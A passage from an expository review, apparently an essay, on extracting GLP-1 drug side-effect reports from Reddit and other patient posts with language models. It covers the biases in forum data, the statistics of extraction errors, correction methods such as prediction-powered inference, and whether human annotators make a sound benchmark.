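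Timing is another possible cause of the gap between the two drugs. Tirzepatide reached the market only in 2022, so its posts come from later years on average. The share of semaglutide posts reporting nausea fell from 44.2% in 2022 to 36.0% in 2025, although the drug had not changed. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between the drugs. People may have learned to raise the dose more slowly, or nausea may have become less novel to write about.

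Xue and colleagues compared the drugs within each year from 2022 to 2026, and users reported nausea less often with tirzepatide in every year. The difference remained when they compared brands approved for the same use and posts of similar length. Timing alone does not explain the difference, and neither does whether a brand is approved for diabetes or weight loss.

In AskGLP1, the share of posts that mention fatigue differs between brands of the same drug. Zepbound and Mounjaro are both tirzepatide, but fatigue appears in 14.1% of Zepbound posts and 11.3% of Mounjaro posts. For Wegovy and Ozempic, which are both semaglutide, the figures are 14.2% and 10.7%. Doctors prescribe Zepbound and Wegovy mainly for weight loss and the other two for diabetes, so the patients differ, and their doses may too.

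A difference in nausea among real users is also compatible with the trials. Trial participants follow a schedule of rising doses, and in the obesity trial most stomach and bowel problems occurred while doses were being increased. Outside trials, people can stay on a low dose, as the writer of the invented post did. If tirzepatide users do this more often, they may really have less nausea, even if the drug causes no less nausea at equally effective doses. The randomized trials show whether the drug itself causes less nausea much more reliably than any number of matching extractions.

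### Limits that better extraction cannot remove

A perfect model would report exactly what every post contained. Several problems would remain, because they arise before the model receives the text.

Sehgal and colleagues note that Reddit users are younger than average, more often male and disproportionately American. People with severe or lasting symptoms may also be more likely to post. Newcomers to a forum about one drug see other people's complaints before describing their own, and a critic on PREreview argues that this makes them notice and report the same symptoms. Thousands of similar posts may therefore be less independent than they look. Adding more posts from the same forums makes the percentages more precise but not more representative.

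Someone who posts about taking Ozempic from a pharmacy probably took Ozempic. For retatrutide, the researchers cannot verify that anyone took it, and products sold outside official channels vary in content, purity and dose, according to InternetUA's *Побічні симптоми. ШІ виявив незвичні зміни в людей, які приймають експериментальний препарат* (2026). Some users also take other experimental substances at the same time.

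*Online-Sourced Retatrutide Complicating Impending Diabetic Ketoacidosis* describes a hospital case in which a man in his thirties with type 1 diabetes developed severe vomiting and diarrhea shortly after injecting a product he had bought online as retatrutide. Nobody tested the product, but a stool culture later grew *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes these symptoms. If he had written on Reddit that he started retatrutide and couldn't stop vomiting, a model would have recorded a side effect, and human annotators would have agreed.

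AskGLP1 has no account identifiers, so it counts posts rather than people, as the Chinese cancer study did. The Penn team counted each user once per symptom, which is better, though people who post often still have more chances to mention any given symptom. The choice seems to matter little for nausea, because the two sets of figures are close. Repeat posters can distort the counts for rare symptoms more easily, because a few people could supply a good part of the total.

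Studies of posts lack a denominator, because nobody knows how many forum members took a drug, felt fine and wrote nothing. The 43.5% in the Penn study is the share of identified users who described a side effect, and it can't be converted into a patient's risk of having one. FAERS has the same gap. Linking posts to prescription records would fill the gap, but that is hardly possible with anonymous accounts, and it would remove the anonymity that makes people willing to write.

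AskGLP1's cleaning step removed bot signatures, near-duplicates, and promotional and referral templates. These rules catch repetitive text but would miss a seller who writes a new personal story each time or has a language model write it. The next step might even favor such posts, since it keeps detailed accounts of personal use, which are easy to generate. Checking more posts by hand would not help much, because human annotators would see the same convincing text.

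The risk that sellers wrote some of the posts is presumably greatest for retatrutide, which anonymous sellers have an obvious motive to promote. Two of the more common side effects reported in that study, increased energy and muscle growth (4.1%), are also effects that a seller might advertise. This is not evidence that sellers wrote the posts, and many real users may have felt energetic. But it would be worth checking whether those reports come disproportionately from new accounts or from accounts that also recommend suppliers.

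### Whether any of the signals has been confirmed

These studies do not confirm either of the Penn team's new signals, and Sehgal and colleagues say other kinds of data are needed to confirm them. In October 2026, Лищук still described the menstrual and temperature complaints as effects that clinical trials had not identified.

AskGLP1 found people who reported feeling cold, and found more of them on tirzepatide than on semaglutide, as the Penn study had. However, the two studies drew on overlapping sets of Reddit users. WebMD reviews, a more independent source, did not clearly show the same difference between the drugs.

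If researchers asked every woman in a placebo-controlled trial about her cycle before and during treatment, the answers could settle much of the question about the menstrual signal. But women on the drug would lose more weight than women on placebo. To separate the drug's effect from that of weight loss, researchers would also have to compare women who had lost similar amounts, or include a group who lost weight by other means.

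## How extraction errors change the conclusions drawn

Most researchers who extract data from posts want an overall figure, such as the share of posts that mention a side effect, or a comparison between two drugs. Errors in individual posts sometimes cancel out in these results, but often they don't. How much they distort the results depends on which errors the model makes and whose posts they affect.

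### Errors in a single percentage

Suppose a model decides, for each post, whether the writer reports one particular side effect. The share of posts it flags is the apparent prevalence:

apparent prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

The false-positive rate is the share of posts without the side effect that the model flags anyway. Specificity is the share of those posts that it doesn't flag, so the two add up to 1.

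Take 10,000 posts, of which 2% report the side effect. AskGLP1's recall for side effects on Reddit was 0.78, and a specificity of 0.99 sounds very good. The model finds 156 of the 200 true reports and wrongly flags 98 of the other 9,800 posts:

0.78 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0254

The apparent prevalence is 2.54%, and only 156 of the 254 flagged posts, about 61%, are correct. The model overcounts the side effect even though it misses more than a fifth of the reports. With the same error rates, it would undercount a common one:

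| True share of posts | Apparent share | Flagged posts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.15% | 14% |
| 2% | 2.54% | 61% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 90% |
| 30% | 24.1% | 97% |

The first row is probably too pessimistic for most rare symptoms. AskGLP1's test scores imply roughly one wrong side effect for every seven Reddit posts across all symptoms, so the false-positive rate for any one rare symptom is usually well below 1%. But for a symptom that appears in one post in 500, the rate has to be far below 1% for the count to be informative.

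If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true share. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

(0.0254 − 0.01) / (0.78 − 0.01) = 0.02

Researchers have to estimate the error rates, and for rare side effects the corrected prevalence is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If annotators check 200 posts without the side effect and find that the model flagged two, the estimated false-positive rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The corrected prevalence is 3.1% at the lower bound and below zero, which is impossible, at the upper bound. A validation sample of a few hundred posts can therefore be too small to correct the result, even if it is large enough to report a respectable accuracy score.

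### Errors that differ between groups

Comparisons are more reliable than single percentages if the model's error rates are the same in both groups. If recall is equal for two drugs and there are no false positives, the ratio of their shares is correct, because the model misses the same fraction of reports for each. False positives move the ratio towards 1, even when they occur at the same rate for both drugs. If the true shares are 4% and 2%, the error rates above reduce the ratio from 2 to about 1.6.

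Differential error, meaning error rates that differ between the groups being compared, can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose 10% of posts about each of two drugs report nausea. A model produces no false positives, but it detects 90% of the reports for drug A and 70% for drug B. This could happen if users of drug A tend to write "nausea" while users of drug B tend to write "felt off after the shot". The apparent shares are then 9% and 7%, a ratio of 1.29 instead of 1.

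| Posts per drug | Reports found for A and B | Apparent ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45 and 35 | 1.29 | 0.84 to 1.97 |
| 5,000 | 450 and 350 | 1.29 | 1.12 to 1.47 |
| 50,000 | 4,500 and 3,500 | 1.29 | 1.23 to 1.34 |

The true ratio is 1. With 500 posts per drug, the confidence interval includes 1, and a careful researcher would report no clear difference. With 50,000, the interval excludes 1, and the false difference appears clear. The interval accounts only for sampling error. A larger sample reduces that error but not the gap in recall, so the interval narrows around the wrong ratio.

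An overall accuracy score can hide errors that differ between the groups being compared. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which is about using language models in place of survey participants, gives an example in which a model scores one group too high by δ/2 and an equally large second group too low by δ/2. The average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ. When comparing two drugs, it is therefore useful to check recall and specificity for each drug separately.

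Misses are harder to check than false positives. In the example with 10,000 posts, a reader can go through all 254 flagged posts in an afternoon, but the 44 missed reports are scattered among 9,746 unflagged posts, about one in 220. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) covers a related case, in which a model's label decides who counts as treated. In its application, removing the misses eliminated the bias, but removing the false positives did not reduce it. The paper recommends checking flagged and unflagged texts separately, using checkers who don't know the outcome.

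### How often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion

The largest test of how labelling errors change conclusions comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, with five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels. One task was to judge whether a sentence from a party manifesto leans left or right on the economy. None of the tasks involved extracting symptoms or medicines from patients' writing.

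They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind a researcher might have, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the difference was statistically significant with only one of the two sets of labels, or significant with both but in opposite directions.

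Conclusions were wrong 31% of the time with the best model, GPT-4o, and about 50% of the time with the smallest ones. Conclusions picked at random would be wrong about 62% of the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's showed none in 32% of cases and the opposite difference in 4%. The 31% figure weights hypotheses with and without a difference equally, so it doesn't estimate how many published findings are wrong.

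Part of the 31% comes from counting any change across the 0.05 significance threshold as a wrong conclusion. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, the two analyses hardly disagree. Errors were most common near the threshold, but Baumann and colleagues also found substantial error rates far from it. The models they tested are also old, and the largest ones did better than the small ones, though the gains shrank with size. I expect a 2026 model to produce wrong conclusions less than 31% of the time on these tasks. How much less is unclear, because some tasks on which models had F1 scores above 0.93 still had wrong conclusions about half the time.

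The "hacking" in the title refers to choosing a model or prompt until the result looks right. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Even among the seven best models, the figure was 70%. A team can do this unintentionally by trying several prompts on its posts and keeping the one with the most interesting result, so it is better to settle on a prompt before looking at any comparison.

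### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

Researchers can correct a total without knowing recall and specificity separately. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name, in which researchers measure the model's net error on a random sample and subtract it.

Suppose a team has 105,000 posts and the same side effect in 2% of them. It draws 5,000 posts at random for annotators and runs the model on everything. In the sample, the annotators find 100 reports (2%), while the model flags 127 posts (2.54%), having missed 22 reports and raised 49 false alarms. The model's share is 0.54 percentage points too high. In the remaining 100,000 posts, it also flags 2.54%, so the corrected share is

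2.54% − (2.54% − 2.00%) = 2.00%

In a real study, the model's two shares would differ slightly by chance, so the corrected share would not exactly equal the annotators' figure. The confidence interval allows for chance in both parts:

±1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / 5,000 + variance of the model's labels / 100,000)

Here the interval is ±0.34 points. The annotators' 5,000 labels alone would give ±0.39, so the model's labels narrow the interval only a little, about as much as 1,400 more human labels would. For a side effect in 30% of posts, with the same recall and specificity, the model's labels would be equivalent to more than 8,000 additional human labels. The method is most useful for common side effects, but rare ones are often the reason for collecting so many posts.

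If the model's false-positive rate were 2% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate for the rare side effect would be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. If those labels carry little information, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

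The same correction works for differential error if the sample includes both drugs. With 1,000 labelled posts per drug, annotators would find that the model's share is about one point too low for drug A and three points too low for drug B. Adding these points back gives 10% for both. With another 50,000 unlabelled posts per drug, the estimated difference between the drugs would be zero, plus or minus 1.3 points. The uncorrected analysis gives a difference of two points, plus or minus 0.3, which looks more precise but is wrong.

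*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, which applies a similar correction to each post, making the results easy to use in a regression. A team can also have annotators label a larger share of some kinds of post than others, such as half of the flagged posts and one in fifty of the rest, as long as it knows each post's chance of selection.

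The method has three steps. A statistical model learns from the human labels how likely each post is to contain a true report, given the language model's answer and other details. To avoid flattering itself, it makes each prediction from labels on other posts. Every post then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

Posts without a human label simply keep the prediction. The researcher then uses the corrected values in place of the labels.

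Suppose the prediction for each flagged post is 0.8, but only 61% are correct. Annotators check half of the flagged posts. A confirmed post gets 0.8 + 0.2/0.5 = 1.2, a rejected one gets 0.8 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.8, and the unlabelled half stay at 0.8. Although a value of −0.8 makes no sense for a single post, the labelled half average 0.42 and the unlabelled half 0.8, so the overall average is 0.61, which is correct despite the bad prediction.

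Extraction errors can distort conclusions even when the model labels most cases correctly. In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### What the corrections assume, and whether they help

Both methods need labels on a random sample of posts with known chances of selection, rather than on whichever posts were easiest to find or only those the model flagged. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) add in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* that the sample must come from the same population as the other posts and must not include posts used to train the model. Otherwise the errors look smaller than they are and the intervals come out too narrow. Tuning a prompt on the labelled posts, as Kouzy and colleagues did with their 100 entries on GLP-1 drugs and cancer, raises the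 same problem.

Researchers disagree about how much the corrections improve on analysing the human labels alone. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared two corrections on four text datasets. On average, both came closer than the human labels alone to the result of labelling everything by hand. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than using only the human labels. The team started at 200 expert labels because the methods were unstable with fewer.

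Baumann and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested 21 remedies, which varied in how they chose texts for human annotators, used the annotators' labels and picked a model. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left the false-positive rate at 30–38%. Corrections lowered it to about the intended 5% at best, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels without a model gave a false-positive rate of about 10%. With 1,000 human labels, leaving out the model gave the lowest overall rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

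These results conflict less than they seem to. One team measured how far estimates were from the right value. The other counted significance decisions, so a valid confidence interval counted as a failure if it was too wide to show a real difference. Many of the social science datasets also had only a few hundred or a few thousand texts, so 1,000 human labels covered much of the data and the model could add little. A sufficiently accurate model can add more when there are a million posts.

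### When the human labels are wrong

All of this treats the human labels as the truth. If they are wrong, the correction moves the estimate to whatever the annotators would have found by labelling every post. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the formula for apparent prevalence to people. If annotators find 90% of true reports and wrongly label 0.5% of other posts, a true share of 2% becomes

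0.9 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.0229

A bigger sample would only make the 2.29% more precise.

Errors can distort comparisons much more than overall percentages. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 items, with two imperfect annotators labelling a tenth of them. Standard design-based supervised learning with the annotators' majority label badly underestimated a relationship whose true strength was 1, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value in any of the three scenarios. The same labels gave nearly the right overall percentage because errors in opposite directions almost cancelled out.

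Majority voting didn't help because both annotators tended to get the same difficult items wrong. This is a problem for the usual routine, in which a senior researcher acts as the expert and settles only the disagreements. If both annotators record pancreatitis when the poster only feared having it, nobody checks the post again. Chew and Williams recommend also sending the expert a random share of the items on which the annotators agree. Their method uses the expert's decisions to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model. It removed nearly all the bias, and where the annotators' labels carried useful information, it had 10–17% less error than using the expert's decisions alone. However, any bias in the expert's decisions carries over into the result.

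*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) uses several annotations of each item and does not require any of them to be perfect. The method is better suited to random mistakes in applying a clear rule than to a rule that is itself wrong. *When algorithms infer gender* describes a study of health records in which reviewers looked only at records with relevant diagnosis codes and so labelled some transgender patients as not transgender. A correction based on those labels would reproduce the undercount of transgender patients.

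Tone, or how bad a symptom sounds, may have no single correct label. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, instead estimate a separate average for each group of annotators. When GPT-5.2 rated how offensive comments were, the intervals from its best prompt contained an age group's true average only 53% of the time. Correcting the model's ratings with a sample of human ratings raised this to 95%. The test was small, but it shows that a recent model can still need correcting.

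### Corrections in health research

The published use of prediction-powered inference that comes closest to patients' posts is probably in verbal autopsies, interviews that help establish why someone died outside the healthcare system. In *From Narratives to Numbers*, Fan, Visokay and colleagues (2024) predicted causes of death from the interviews' free text and extended the method to handle several causes at once. The corrected results matched the true ones whether the predictions came from GPT-4 or from a much simpler and less accurate method.

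*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) covers the case where researchers buy data extracted from clinical records by a company and never see the labelled sample. They analyse the data with Cox regression, which relates patients' characteristics to how soon an event such as death occurs. Recall and precision aren't enough to correct the bias from extraction errors, because two systems with identical scores can bias the result by different amounts, for instance if one overestimates age only in treated patients.

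Sondhi therefore asks companies to report how the true values change with the extracted ones. With a single variable, researchers can correct an estimated effect by dividing it by this slope. If true values rise by 0.8 for each one-unit rise in the extracted values, an estimated effect of 0.40 becomes 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50. With several variables, they can use a table of such slopes. The correction worked well in simulations, but it assumes that extraction errors don't depend on the outcome. It is least reliable for yes-or-no variables, which are most of what researchers extract from posts.

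Forum studies can easily use these methods, because the whole collection is available from the start and a random sample is easy to draw. The Chinese cancer study described earlier already has nearly all the data needed. Weighting its labelled samples of kept and rejected posts by the number of posts each represents gives about 57,500 first-person accounts, with a 95% interval of roughly 43,000 to 72,000. That is around twice the model's count, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from checking only 200 of the rejected posts.

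Checking more posts by hand would be cheap. Snell and colleagues estimated that human labelling costs about 25 cents a post, so 5,000 labels would cost around $1,250. Expert labels, or several labels per post, would cost more.

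## Should models be judged against human annotators?

Nearly every score and correction described so far depends on human labels. Many researchers also consider a model good enough if it agrees with annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. This standard is reasonable for some clinical variables but misleading for others, because two annotators can agree and both be wrong.

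### The case for the human baseline

Without a model, a research team usually has to pay people to read the text, and people make mistakes. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from studies published between 1978 and 2008. People who only typed data into a database got about 0.3% of fields wrong, or 0.14% if two people entered everything independently. People who looked for the answers in medical records got 6.57% wrong, and the rate in individual studies ranged from 0.7% to 27.8%. At 6.57%, a form with 15 fields, like the one for AskDocs posts, would contain about one mistake on average.

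A model can be shown to be more accurate than a human annotator when the correct answers are known in advance. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, May, Greß and colleagues (2025) made a table of 14 variables, such as mutations, treatments and survival, for each of 240 fictional lung cancer patients. Two language models wrote clinical letters from the table, and a third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted the variables from the letters. On sets of 40 letters, it was 99.8% accurate when it extracted one variable at a time and 99.5% accurate when it extracted all 14 at once. A human annotator was 98% accurate and took more than two hours, while the model took less than four minutes to extract all 14 variables at once.

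Forty letters with 14 variables each give 560 answers, so the person made about 11 mistakes and the model between one and three. Only one person took part. May and colleagues call the model's scores an upper bound because letters written by language models are probably tidier than real ones. But the correct answers didn't come from annotators, so the model could score higher than a person.

In most studies, a model that corrects an annotator's mistake is marked wrong. When *Infherno* tested six models on synthetic discharge letters, each had one false positive, which turned out to be an error in the human reference. *Infherno* also included a closer comparison of the model with the human annotator. Where they differed in quality, the model did better nearly twice as often as it did worse, usually because it included details that the annotator had left out.

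Some posts also have no agreed label for a model to match. One AskDocs writer has had poison ivy for four days and asks whether it is contagious. One student labelled the post as a question about a diagnosis, and two labelled it as a question about symptoms. Snell and colleagues found that the models disagreed with people in much the same way as two randomly chosen students disagreed with each other, and concluded that it may be reasonable to give a model's labels the same weight as human ones.

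Experts can disagree even more. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions on Reddit*, Rashid (2026) had two experts judge the sentiment of 200 posts. They agreed on only 59% of the posts (kappa 0.344) before settling their differences. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest of ten models, made 52 errors on a test set of 150 posts. Of these errors, 29 (55.8%) were on posts where the experts had disagreed and the final label depended on which expert prevailed.

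Together, these arguments make a strong case for judging models against human annotators. Rejecting a model that is 95% accurate makes little sense if the person who replaces it is 93% accurate, slower and more expensive. It also makes little sense to demand a score that no human expert could reach on a question with no settled answer.

### What agreement can establish

Suppose two annotators answer a yes-or-no question about 100 posts, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them. Each annotator is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81 posts (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on one (0.1 × 0.1). When both are wrong they also agree, since there is only one wrong answer, so they agree on 82 posts. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement:

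kappa = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

Suppose the annotators had the same poor training and misread the same kinds of post, but each still answered "yes" half the time.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 51 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 31 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 18 |
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy of each annotator | 90% | 60% |

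When two annotators disagree, at least one must be wrong, so if they agree 82% of the time, their average accuracy can't exceed 91%. But agreement sets no useful minimum on accuracy. A model that agrees with an annotator 82% of the time could likewise be 90% or 60% accurate.

Studies can also make the human baseline too easy to beat. They often compare how often two annotators agree with each other to how often the model matches the final labels, after someone has settled the annotators' disputes. In the example with independent mistakes, an expert who settled all 18 disputes correctly would produce final labels that are right on 99 posts. A model just as accurate as the annotators, at 90%, would match about 89 of the final labels, so it would look seven points better than the annotators, who agreed on 82%.

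Disagreement between annotators does not explain all of a model's misses either. A perfect model would match each of these annotators on 90% of posts, which is more often than they match each other.

If annotators share a bias, the scores can rank models in the wrong order. Imagine 1,000 posts, including 100 in which the writer only fears a side effect. The annotators record all 100 fears as side effects and label the other 900 posts correctly. One model makes the same mistake, and another labels the fears correctly. Each model mislabels 50 of the other 900 posts.

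| | Model that shares the mistake | Model that reads the fears correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on which it matches the annotators | 950 | 850 |
| Posts on which it is right | 850 | 950 |

If a model outscores a more accurate one because it repeats the annotators' mistake, a team that chose by score would pick the worse model. Adjusting a prompt to fit the same labels would do similar harm, since each improvement in the score could come from copying that mistake.

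A model can agree with one annotator as closely as a second annotator does and still miss items that both annotators found. *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (Sturm, Berg and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on scientific abstracts rather than patient posts. Two raters judged which of 199 abstracts named a relevant cohort, meaning a group of research participants. One rater marked 30 abstracts and the other 45. GPT-4o matched the stricter rater better (F1 0.82) than the other rater did (0.69), and the team concludes that it performed within the range of human agreement. But it missed six of the 26 abstracts that both raters had marked.

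GPT-4o also applied the instructions narrowly, which probably raised its score when judged against the stricter rater. Neither rater's labels can show whether this narrow reading was correct.

The argument for giving model labels equal weight in the AskDocs study has a similar gap, because a model and a student can have the same kappa on a field but disagree with the other annotators about completely different posts. The model is much like another student if its disagreements are on ambiguous posts, but worse if they are on posts with an obvious answer.

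In Rashid's breakdown, 55.8% of Gemini's errors were on posts where the experts had disagreed. The experts disagreed on 41% of all posts, so if that rate also holds for the test set, about 41% of errors made at random would have been on disputed posts. By this rough check, Gemini's errors do cluster on ambiguous posts. But 23 were on posts where the experts had independently agreed, roughly a quarter of all such posts, and ambiguity can't easily explain those.

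Low agreement can also make a model look worse than it is. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark the exact words that contained errors or propaganda in non-medical texts. The models agreed only moderately with people, but made mistakes about as often as skilled crowd workers. There can be several defensible ways to mark the same passage, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the model made mistakes.

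### Objections to treating a model as another annotator

Even if a model and a person have the same error rate, their errors may have different consequences. If 20 people each label 5,000 posts and one misreads a rule, the mistake affects at most 5% of the posts. A single model labeling all 100,000 can repeat the mistake wherever the rule applies.

A consistent mistake is easier to repair, however, because the team can correct the prompt and run the model again. At the prices in the AskDocs study, rerunning GPT-3.5 would cost far less than hiring the annotators again, but rerunning GPT-4 would cost more than twice as much as hiring them. The team can fix the mistake only if someone notices it, and a second model may not reveal it. People with the same training can also share a mistake.

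In Rashid's study, Gemini matched the experts' final label on only about 65% of the test posts, but it gave the same answer as another model, GPT-OSS, on 92.3% of 400 unlabelled posts. If Gemini did no better on the unlabelled posts, the two models would have given the same wrong answer on at least 27% of them. On comments, they agreed only 46.3% of the time. High agreement between models on one kind of text therefore doesn't guarantee that they are right, or that they will agree on another kind.

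People can also say that they are unsure, compare their answers and go back to the source. *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked in a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal. A second abstractor independently repeated 215 cases, and a program listed the 2,394 fields on which the two differed. Both abstractors then met staff from the study's data centre by video and looked up the correct values in the records. Only 573 of the differences were errors by the first abstractor.

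That is an error rate of about 1.2% of all fields, or 3.0% of the fields that contained a value. Both figures are well below the pooled 6.57%, and the rate fell further as the checks continued. The checks were not the only reason for the low rate, because the abstractors had formal training before they began. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the program listed nothing when both abstractors made the same mistake.

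Models can also flag possible problems in a text if the instructions ask them to. May and colleagues introduced a typing error, a contradiction or ambiguity, and a missing value into each of 40 letters. The typing errors did not reduce accuracy, but the other problems reduced it substantially. When the model first listed possible problems and a person clarified them, nearly all of the lost accuracy returned. In a hospital, that person may be able to find a missing value elsewhere in the patient's record, but for an anonymous forum post there is usually no other source to check.

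Comparisons between models and human annotators are fairer when they cover the whole procedure, including any checking. Comparing a model working alone with two abstractors who check each other would be unfair, as would comparing a model and a reviewer with one hurried student. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, extraction by a model followed by human verification was more accurate than fully manual review. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* reports that its system found an outcome that human reviewers had missed. These results support using models and people together more than replacing one with the other.

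Equal error rates can also hide differences in how harmful the errors are. Suppose a person and a model each record 200 of 10,000 doses incorrectly. The person mostly leaves out the unit, while the model turns "2.5" into "25" in 50 cases. The model's errors would be much more dangerous if someone acted on them. Errors might also fall mainly on one group of patients, which an overall rate would not show.

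People also make dangerous and uneven errors, so the models' errors are a reason to count serious errors separately for both, not to prefer people. A separate count sometimes favours the models. On a further 106 pregnancy posts, Gemini and GPT-OSS had unimpressive overall F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68, but each found 56 of the 58 posts that experts considered negative. They might therefore help to choose which posts a person should read first, depending on how many of the other 48 they also flagged as negative.

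"Human level" can also mean almost anything, because it depends on who did the work and what they had to do.

| People | What they labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractors in studies from 1978 to 2008 | Medical records | 6.57% of fields wrong |
| Trained abstractors with repeated checks | Records of newborns | 3.0% of filled fields wrong |
| One annotator | Synthetic cancer letters | 2% of answers wrong |
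| Two certified abstractors | Records of heart procedures | Agreed on about 98% of answers |
| Two experts | Sentiment of pregnancy posts | Agreed on 59% of posts |

The last two rows give agreement, which can't be converted into an error rate. The AskDocs annotators were medical students who had about a minute and a half per post, so matching them is an easier test than matching certified abstractors who have a full record and time to read it.

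More experienced people don't always make fewer errors when extracting data. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study in which people working alone to extract data from journal articles had an error rate of about 30%, whatever their experience. In the project's own pilot data, though, less experienced people made more errors.

It is sensible to compare a model with the person who would otherwise do the job, but for very large collections there is often no such person. At the 25 cents per post that Snell and colleagues estimated, labelling the 1,030,309 posts that AskGLP1 sorted would cost more than $250,000. Without a model, such a study would realistically have a few thousand human labels and a wider confidence interval. A team can judge whether the model improves on that by examining the final estimate, without first deciding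 whether the model labels posts as well as a person.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal rule for deciding when a model may replace annotators. At least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels the same items. The researchers then follow these steps:

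1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, measure how well that annotator's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the model's label matches them.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's share, because human labels cost more, and test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the remainder. The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
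5. Repeat this for each annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose a model and one annotator do equally well on 70 of 100 posts, the annotator does better on 18, and the model does better on 12. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.82 and the annotator's is 0.88. If the annotator is an expert, the model's share only has to exceed 0.68, and it clearly does (p ≈ 0.006). If the annotator is a crowd worker, the threshold is 0.78 and the result is inconclusive (p ≈ 0.23).

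The model therefore beats the expert but not the crowd worker, even though the labels are the same. This makes sense if the main concern is cost, but it seems backwards for clinical data, where teams tend to hire experts for the variables on which mistakes matter most. Calderon and colleagues suggest that high-stakes fields could require a model to beat more than half of the annotators. Reducing the allowance for experts would address the problem more directly.

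In their own tests, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt, but success often depended on the question. For photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on colour but struggled with features of shape, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. A model used to fill in a clinical form therefore needs a separate test for each variable.

The test also rewards agreement with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that for categories such as "yes" and "no", a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score. If all three annotators mistake a fear of pancreatitis for a side effect, a model that reads the post correctly scores worse than they do on that post. A model that passes can stand in for one of these annotators, which is useful only if the annotators do the task well.

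Most studies of patient posts couldn't use the test because they had only two annotators per post. Snell and colleagues could have used it on the 800 AskDocs posts that three students labelled. That would have been a better basis for giving model labels equal weight than a comparison with one pair of students.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item, though each item still needs at least three human labels. This version repeatedly draws a panel of labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, disagreement may rise by up to a tenth, so if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale similar to kappa, agreement in the mixed panel must stay above about 0.56.

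Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35.3%). With the best of five prompting techniques for each pairing, they passed in 95 (47.3%), though some of the extra passes may be due to chance because each pairing had five attempts.

The researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the annotators have too little shared judgment for a model to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest testing the model against each group separately. For patient posts, a team might run one test against clinicians and another against people who have the condition.

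### The VALID framework

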